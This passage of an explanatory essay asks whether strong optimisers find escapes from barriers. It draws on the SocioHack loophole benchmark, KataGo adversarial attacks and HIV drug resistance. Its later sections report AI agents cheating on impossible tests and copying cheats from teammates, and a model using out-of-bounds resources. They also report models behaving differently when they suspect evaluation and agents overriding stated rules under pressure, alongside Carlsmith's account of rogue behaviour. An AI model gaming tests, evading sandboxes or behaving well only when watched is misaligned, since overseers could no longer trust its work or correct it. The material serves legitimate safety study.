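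Something similar happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Computer scientists had used it for years to argue that other problems were hard, until an OpenAI model refuted it in October. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possible solution for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit. Although the hypothesis was false, this algorithm does not lower the barrier that people had used the hypothesis to justify for any puzzle that anyone will ever try to solve.

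The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the post-quantum standards, assessed Anthropic's lattice results too. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it "remains confident" in the standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The joint statement says that the weaknesses in older cryptography don't affect the post-quantum standards.

These systems' survival is better evidence than a similar record from 2020 would be, because the searchers were stronger. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improvement in quantum attacks on lattices without the special structure that the standards use. But outsiders don't know how hard the companies tried, and CIRG has asked them to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.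 CIRG also expects the quantum attack to improve soon. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery is less likely to break them all, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. But replacing a scheme can't protect messages already recorded. Valsorda warns that an attacker who stored encrypted traffic years ago may be able to read it once breaking the old scheme becomes practical.

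## Do stronger optimisers find the escapes that exist?

A proof can show that a barrier has no escape of a certain kind, but few barriers have such a proof. The obvious way to test the others is to run an optimiser against them and count how many of the escapes it finds, but people rarely know how many exist. This is less of a problem in law, because legislatures and regulators publish the amendments they have used to close loopholes.

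### Loopholes that somebody has already closed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses such amendments to build SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, with the historical fixes removed and kept as an answer key. Another twenty are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last twenty retell those in fictional worlds.

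A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan in ordinary English. A second model uses a list of actions that the first can't see to identify which ones the plan involves, then works out the results. In the airline system, for example, a traveller gets one point for each dollar saved and fifty for arriving. One plan included booking a cheap flight that changes planes in the traveller's real destination, taking only hand luggage, and skipping the second leg.

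Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, SocioHack adds a rule against it, and later plans must obey that rule. This is close to an automated version of the story about the happiness AI. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, but after each round reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kinds of plans that earned the most.

The researchers compared this with three simpler kinds of search, each with the same number of plans to try. The table gives the percentage of fixes that each method recovered. A method recovered a fix if at least one of its plans used the loophole that the fix closes.

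| Method | Real regulations | Invented systems | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n: write all the plans at once, with no learning | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolution: combine and mutate earlier attempts | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeated prompting: show an unchanged model the growing list of patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

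Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but an untrained model writing plans in a single batch still found more than half of the known loopholes, so most of them must have been fairly easy to find. Tests on other models support this. A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) recovered 51.9% of the fixes after reinforcement learning, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family recovered 51.6%.

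Raising the penalties hardly helped. In a social-media system, for instance, an account suspension deducts 100 points. Liu and colleagues multiplied such penalties by up to 20, which would raise this one to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole but recovered nearly as many fixes overall. It also recovered about as many with no penalties at all. This makes sense if most of the loopholes are plans that don't trigger the penalties, because changing the size of the penalties wouldn't affect those plans' scores.

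A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, made little difference either. In a smaller test on three of the systems, the model recovered 70% of the fixes without a KL penalty and between 67% and 73% with one, depending on the penalty's strength. Making the model's choice of words less random reduced the figure most, to 57%, apparently because the model then tried fewer kinds of plans.

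The researchers also ran five of the systems for 100 rounds instead of the usual ten. Loopholes kept accumulating, and by the end the totals ranged from 12 in the American basketball salary cap rules to 65 in the airline system. Many patches addressed a plan's wording but not its mechanism, so later plans could use the same trick while appearing more compliant.

But the patches seem to have helped. The highest score came in the first round in the airline system and in the second round in a credit-card system. The later loopholes were worth less, so a rising count of loopholes doesn't mean rising harm. In the last round, no plans passed the checks in four of the five systems. The patches may have closed every loophole the model could still find, or they may have become so restrictive that legitimate plans failed too.

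### What the percentage leaves out

The 61.25% figure is a share of the loopholes that regulators have fixed, not of all feasible loopholes. Regulators can fix only the loopholes they know about, and they usually know about a loophole because somebody has used it. Suppose a regulation had ten loopholes that people had used and ninety that nobody had noticed. An optimiser that found six of the ten and none of the ninety would score 60%, but it would have found only 6% of all the loopholes. If it had also found some of the ninety, it would get no credit for them. Liu and colleagues found that about 13% of the distinct strategies on real regulations matched no known fix, but an unmatched strategy may not work.

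The model had probably also read about many of the real loopholes during its original training. In a system based on American drug patents, it first found that a company could hold up a cheaper competitor with several 30-month delays in a row, a tactic Congress stopped in 2003. Later it found that companies could pay competitors to stay out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. It then found tricks that Congress has discussed but not banned. The model may have worked these out for itself, but a model that had read a few articles on drug patents might produce the same list.

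The systems with planted loopholes are a better test of discovery, since nobody had written about them. Reinforcement learning did no better than simpler search on these systems. It matched evolution on the invented systems and scored 8.5 points below best-of-n on the fictional versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that each planted system has its loopholes concentrated in one place, so there is little left to learn once a search has found them. Training on other systems did help. At its best, a model trained only on the real regulations beat one trained on the planted systems by more than 15 points.

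The reward also pushed the model towards loopholes, even if the instructions did not. A plan earned nothing if it broke a patch. Otherwise it earned half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank within its batch. Once the most profitable tricks had been closed, the surest way to set a new record was to find one the patches didn't cover. SocioHack is therefore good evidence about what happens when developers reward new strategies that comply with the patches, but weaker evidence about training with an ordinary reward.

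The scoring also slightly favours plans that mention many things. The airline plan alone matched nine of the ten historical fixes, partly because it also recommended comparing fuel surcharges between airlines. Those nine matches are not nine separate discoveries, even though the automated judge is usually right about whether a plan and a fix concern the same loophole. When the researchers checked 100 of its decisions against human ones, 93 agreed.

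### Stories without a denominator

Other evidence comes from training runs that went wrong. Two of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected show that finding an escape can take little searching.

In one case, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each soldier. The designers gave the agents points for damaging enemy units or their shields. One of the game's alien races has shields that grow back, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and shoot them again. If an enemy had 100 points of health and 50 of shield, for example, killing it at once would earn 150 points, while letting the shield recover ten times first would earn 650. After the designers corrected the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

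The other case is about an agent learning to play Pokémon Red, in which a player explores a large world, catching and training creatures. Players can go for a long time without achieving anything the game recognises, so the programmer, Whidden, rewarded the agent for reaching any screen that looked sufficiently different from those it had seen before. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then stopped in a part of the first town with rippling water, animated flowers and people walking about, because their movement kept producing screens different enough to earn rewards. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as different, and that single change was enough to get the agent to explore the rest of the map.

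Both agents were already close to the escape before they found it. An agent that shoots at shields will sometimes see one recover, and an agent that walks through a town will pass the flowers. Each also got its extra reward at once, so training could reinforce the behaviour immediately.

Cases like these don't show how often optimisers find escapes, because few people write up the runs in which the agents simply won their battles. Even a count of all the training runs wouldn't be enough, because we would also need to know how many of them had an escape available.

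*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) provides data on a related question, how often AI agents break the rules. The agents had two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible on a particular chip. An automated judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs, or about 6%, as violations.

In the same experiment, agents that could recognise a good option often failed to find it because they tried too few, so an agent's ability shouldn't be confused with how much it searches. The best agent made the model about 8.1 times as fast as a basic version, while a simple program that tried different settings for two hours made it 11.5 times as fast. The agents knew about most of the relevant techniques and listed them in their notes, but a typical agent tried only one set of settings other than the default and spent much of its time repairing or measuring what it had. The comparison slightly favours the simple program,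 because the researchers had already chosen which settings it could vary, and stronger models have come out since.

Stronger models sometimes succeed where weaker ones failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two new models got into a hardened test network in every completed run, which an earlier model had never done. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the newest model a head start.

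### A winning strategy that self-play missed

The board game Go provides good evidence that a strong optimiser may not find everything there is to find. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. By 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip.

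Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked nearly every time when KataGo played without looking ahead, and the adversary needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

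When trained again, the adversary found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't fall until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

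Human amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

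An enormous amount of optimisation failed to find a winning strategy against KataGo that a person can learn from a few game records. Self-play normally removes weaknesses, because a program that discovers one can use it against its own copy, which then learns to defend. KataGo probably missed this weakness because it used the same faulty evaluation to choose its attacks as it did to defend. If it rates a ring of stones as safe, it doesn't attack the ring, so it never learns that the attack works.

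More search didn't fix the weakness either. When KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of the time.

The adversary was trained from scratch, so it didn't share KataGo's evaluation of rings. Its training was also better guided. An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program and learned very little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough. It could also check how KataGo would respond to any position.

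This case partly supports both sides. A critic of barriers can point out that an extremely strong program had a serious gap that people had missed in three years of public use. But the optimiser that found the gap was much weaker than the strongest Go-playing optimiser available to the public, and it succeeded because somebody had aimed it at KataGo's mistakes.

### Repairing KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried one, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, using 8% of the computing power the defence had needed, it won 92% of games with a slightly different ring.

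They then ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo learned to defend against the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last adversary from the arms race won 42% even at 65,536 positions a move, but its training took about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo's.

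For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary with extra training.

None of these defences removed the vulnerability, but they increased the computing power needed to find new attacks. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them once they had been seen. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks. So far, though, it learns to handle each shape separately, even though the new rings look much like the old ones to a person and are no harder to defend against.

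### Why HIV escapes from one drug but rarely from three

Drug resistance in HIV provides much better data on the same question. HIV has a genome of nearly 10,000 letters, and natural selection favours the copies that reproduce best. An antiviral drug is a barrier to reproduction, and a mutation that lets the virus reproduce despite the drug is an escape. The virus cannot plan around the drug, so escape depends on how often a suitable mutation arises and whether it spreads.

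The virus copies its genome each time it infects a cell. In 1995 Louis Mansky and Howard Temin measured its error rate at about three mistakes per 100,000 letters copied. Since each letter can change into any of three others, a particular change at a particular place happens in very roughly one copy in 100,000.

Alan Perelson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that an untreated patient produces about ten billion virus particles a day. Most of them never infect a cell, but estimates of newly infected cells still run from about ten million to a hundred million a day. The table uses the higher figure and assumes that all the mutations must arise in the same act of copying.

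| Particular mutations needed at once | Chance per newly infected cell | Average wait for one such virus |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | A minute and a half |
| Two | 1 in 10 billion | 100 days |
| Three | 1 in 10^15 | 27,000 years |

Some drugs, such as lamivudine and nevirapine, fail after a single mutation. Patients given these drugs almost certainly have some resistant virus before taking the first tablet, and treatment removes its competitors. Xiping Wei and colleagues reported in 1995 that resistant virus had almost completely replaced the original type in patients' blood after two weeks of nevirapine.

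Population size matters much less than the number of mutations needed. Doubling the amount of virus halves the waiting times in the table, while requiring one more mutation makes the wait 100,000 times as long. A combination of drugs also prevents most new infections, so the virus has far fewer chances to mutate.

Starting the drugs together is important. If a patient takes one drug until it fails, then a second, then a third, the virus needs only one mutation each time, and each mutant spreads through the viral population before the next drug is started. This resembles the lock whose groups of switches click one at a time. Each mutation takes a minute and a half to appear and some weeks to spread, whereas all three would take 27,000 years to appear together. Doctors often added or switched drugs in this way before combination therapy became standard in the mid-1990s.

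A trial published in 1997 by Roy Gulick and colleagues shows the difference in practice. All the patients had already taken the drug zidovudine for at least six months. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre of blood in 28 of the 31 patients who took zidovudine, lamivudine and a new type of drug, indinavir. The same was true of 12 of the 28 who took indinavir alone, and none of the 30 who took only zidovudine and lamivudine. The trial measured the amount of virus rather than resistance, but the two are closely linked, because a virus that keeps reproducing during treatment can keep accumulating mutations.

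The figure of 27,000 years is too optimistic as a forecast. Two viruses that infect the same cell can exchange parts of their genomes, which may combine mutations that arose separately. Some resistant virus also exists before treatment, and a patient may have caught a strain already resistant to one of the drugs. If a patient stops taking a combination, the drug that leaves the body most slowly may be the only one still acting for days. Drugs can also share a weakness, like the brick walls in the earlier example. One common mutation makes the virus resistant to both nevirapine and efavirenz, so pairing those two would be little better than using one.

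Whether the virus escapes depends on how many changes it must make before they help much, not just on the number of drugs. In two trials that Pedro Cahn and colleagues reported in 2019, more than 700 people took only dolutegravir and lamivudine. None of those whose treatment failed in the first 48 weeks had developed resistance. Dolutegravir is hard to escape because the virus usually needs several changes to resist it well, and the first ones help only a little.

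### What predicts success

Three factors explain most of these results: how common the escapes are, whether partial progress helps the search, and whether the search is aimed at finding them.

| Search | How common escapes were | Help from partial progress | What the search selected for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on real regulations | Common | None | Nothing, since it kept every plan | Over half of the known fixes |
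| KataGo against itself | Rare in its own games | Misleading | Winning against a copy | Missed the ring attack |
| The adversary against KataGo | Rare at first | Plenty, from weaker versions | Winning against KataGo | Found the ring attack |
| HIV against one drug such as nevirapine | Common | Not needed | Reproducing despite the drug | Resistance within weeks |
| HIV against three drugs together | Extremely rare | Very little | Reproducing despite the drugs | Resistance is uncommon |

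A search can do without one of these if it has enough of another. The untrained model in SocioHack had no help from partial progress, but it found many loopholes because there were plenty of easy ones. The adversary in Go started with almost no chance of beating KataGo at full strength, but each weaker version it beat brought it closer. HIV has an enormous population and must find an escape to survive, yet it usually fails against a good drug combination because escapes are very rare and partial ones don't help.

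The amount of search alone is a poor guide to whether an optimiser will find the escapes that exist. KataGo had used about seven times as much computing power as the adversary that beat it. Within one kind of search, more effort usually helps, as it did when the Go researchers gave an old adversary more training. But it is a mistake to compare different kinds of search by size alone, or to assume that a search that succeeded at one thing has covered everything nearby.

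The owner of a barrier can sometimes make escapes rarer by requiring several independent steps at once, and make a search less likely to find them by removing any reward for completing only some of the steps. Combination therapy does both. A regulator who closes one loophole at a time does neither, although this still seems to have made SocioHack's remaining loopholes less profitable.

This pattern fits the cases partly because it was drawn from them. In a fairer test, researchers would predict the result before anyone attacked the barrier. They could plant one, ten or a hundred loopholes in copies of the same invented rule system, reward partial progress in half of the copies, and measure how quickly searches of different strengths found a loophole. They would know how many escapes each copy had, except for any they had added by accident.

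## Does the ability to exploit bring the inclination?

In one version of the tax example, the accountants found a way round the tax, but the haulage company's owner did not act on it. The strong claim does not allow for that choice, because it assumes that an optimiser takes whatever raises its score. The assumption is true by definition of a program that lists its options and picks the one with the highest score. It is less obviously true of a trained AI model, which may care about something other than the score that shaped it, as Turner argued with the example of the two children.

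Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often models take an available escape. But a low rate may reflect either reluctance or a lack of skill. A model that cheats on 20% of tasks might be able to cheat on all of them but usually hold back, or it might cheat whenever it can work out how.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took ordinary programming problems and altered the tests that check the code so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number, while one test passes only if the function turns 2 into 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so any model whose code passed must have cheated.

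On problems from real software projects, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, as the strong claim predicts. But two newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

The wording of the instructions sometimes greatly affected how often models cheated. On short programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The wording made no significant difference to how well models solved the ordinary versions of the puzzles. GPT-5 was evidently able to cheat on at least 92% of the contradictory puzzles under either wording, but it almost never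 did when told clearly what to do instead. The strict wording worked less well on another OpenAI model, o3, which still cheated 33% of the time. Wording also mattered less on the software problems with contradictory tests, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

Letting models hand a faulty software problem to a human also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the original cheating may have occurred because the models had no other way to finish.

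### Rates from one model to the next

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports a large jump in benchmark scores. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives cheating rates for Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
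| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer, with neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 but cheated less in every row. It also responded better to being told not to cheat, whereas the same instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse at the computer tasks, perhaps by chance. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but warned that its skills made it "more capable at working around restrictions".

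The pattern continued in September with Mythos 5.1, which outperformed Mythos 5 on most capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model successfully cheated in training environments "at or near the lowest rates of any recent model". Those rates come from screening the model's training, not from a separate set of impossible tasks. But Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

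In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used out-of-bounds resources in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Lower capability does not explain the drop. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the newer model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it had also become better at finding software flaws.

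We can't compare all these percentages directly, because the tasks and instructions differ. For example, GPT-5's 76% and Mythos Preview's 37.5% don't show which of the two is more inclined to cheat. Comparisons within one test are more useful. Cheating rates rose with capability across most of the models in ImpossibleBench but fell across recent Claude models. Anthropic was also trying to reduce cheating during this period, so its figures are good evidence that a developer can make a model more capable and less inclined to cheat at the same time. They don't show that greater capability reduces the inclination to cheat by itself.

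### A model that suspects a test

A model might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this worry is greater for Mythos 5.2 than for its predecessors. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where suspecting a test influenced the model's choices. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even of whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

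As a rough calculation, suppose that suspicion kept Mythos 5.2 from breaking the rules in 43% of the out-of-bounds scenarios too. All its violations would then come from the other 57%, where the rate would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. To explain the whole drop, suspicion would need to have held the model back in about 92% of scenarios, even assuming Mythos 5 never suspected anything.

Unfortunately, 92% is possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But considering the possibility is different from acting on it, and the two tests used different scenarios. Much of the drop is probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

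### What the others are doing

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems from ImpossibleBench to test whether agents cheat more when they see others cheat. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

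Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that the record did not affect the agents only by teaching them how to cheat, which would have changed their ability rather than their inclination. In this experiment, 68 agents working alone saw no one else's code, only a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of them cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence contained nothing about how to cheat, so at least 30 of the agents that saw it already knew how.

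Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record showed that the tests had accepted it, 96% copied it. When it also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Both approval and having a working example to copy affected whether agents cheated.

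A warning from an honest teammate helped most if it came early. After reading the same warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already labelled it as accepted.

Models differed a great deal, and the differences did not follow their strength. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an old model, but only from 17% to 58% for the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Those reports show that it had noticed the fault, so confusion is unlikely to explain its restraint. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

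Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a cheat arose without anyone planting it. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The news spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes DeepMind's explanation that some agents were reluctant at first but then cheated "in response to competitive pressure".

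Only 14% of the agents cheated, though, and about a quarter reported the cheating. All the agents had the same library, so many of those that stayed honest could presumably have used the flaw too. Their honesty made no difference to the 34 conjectures, because a few willing agents were enough. Someone who owns a barrier meant to contain many agents needs to know how the least scrupulous of them will behave, and can't learn much about that from the average.

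### Rules that get in the way

Circumstances can also change how an agent treats a rule, even when nobody else is breaking it. Jiang and Tang (2026) study what happens when an agent can't finish its task without breaking a stated constraint, in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. In one of their scenarios, a user must reach a destination by a deadline that only a flight would meet, but the agent's rules forbid flights. In some cases no plan satisfies both the user and the rules, so the right response is to refuse and explain why.

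Jiang and Tang report that agents in this position tend to recognise the constraint but override it, justifying the violation as a necessary compromise for the user's sake. This differs from exploiting a loophole, because nothing is wrong with the rule's wording. They also find that models with stronger reasoning abandon the rules faster, because they are better at constructing justifications. This finding supports the strong claim more directly than anything in Anthropic's figures, since greater ability here seems to bring greater willingness.

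Jiang and Tang's preliminary study is less convincing on this point. They lengthened travel-planning tasks to more than fifty steps, or made the agents' tools unreliable, and found that the agents satisfied fewer constraints. But an agent may lose track of a hotel budget after fifty steps, which is a failure of memory rather than a choice. The scenarios with a direct conflict are better evidence of choice, though Jiang and Tang designed them so that the most obvious route to success broke a rule. These scenarios also don't show how often agents meet such conflicts in ordinary work.

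### How far a system's motives must hold

If inclination depends on circumstances, a system that behaves well now may behave differently once it has more options. Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, discusses this problem in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange motives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith thinks the motives may well be strange, but that they don't have to be exactly right to avoid catastrophe.

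Carlsmith thinks it matters most whether a system rejects options for what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. A person can refuse to steal without having worked out the best possible distribution of property. Similarly, an AI could refuse to seize power without sharing our view of what the far future should look like. Its refusals need to hold only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though specially designed pictures can fool them in ways that would never fool a person.

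This standard is easier to meet than perfection, but it gets harder to meet as a system's options widen. Small chances of failure add up over many dangerous situations, and a more capable system will probably face more of these situations because more plans become feasible for it. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which he wants people to use for research on making their successors safe.

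In his account, whether a system goes rogue depends on four things: how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, how much it fears the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Greater ability weakens the fear, since a system that expects to succeed has little reason to worry about failure. Its restraint then depends more on its aversion to the forbidden options.

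Carlsmith concedes that an aversion can have gaps. A system with a long-term goal might look for the nearest unblocked strategy, the closest plan that its aversions allow. One that refused to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. He also says that his argument gives no extra reassurance that systems aren't faking good motives, or that good motives will carry over to new situations the first time it really matters. Strange motives make both problems worse because their effects are harder to predict.

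He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if a system optimised the long-term future extremely hard for values that were even slightly wrong, the result would be roughly worthless to us, and that current methods can't produce a system safe enough for that job. He also thinks that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power would be "extremely dangerous". He is more optimistic than they are that it might work, but shares their alarm that anyone would need to try.

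### When training selects for the inclination

Training can change a system's scruples as well as its abilities, which weakens Carlsmith's case. Anthropic found that some environments used to train Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded a forbidden shortcut, and that the habit of taking it then spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

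A small reward can have a large effect if training repeats it. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of it doing so. After ten rounds it takes the shortcut 91% of the time, even if it has become no cleverer. Here optimisation pressure acts directly on the choice step, and the model's earlier reluctance gives little protection unless the developers notice what they are rewarding.

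Training that penalises the shortcut can also make it rarer. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can sometimes achieve this faster than ability grows. Defenders of barriers can fairly claim that ability and inclination vary separately in today's systems, and that anyone who predicts a system's behaviour from its power alone will often be wrong. GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% would be enough to establish both points.

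Nobody has shown that the separation would last under much stronger selection, and critics of barriers can point out that the developers are unsure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance".
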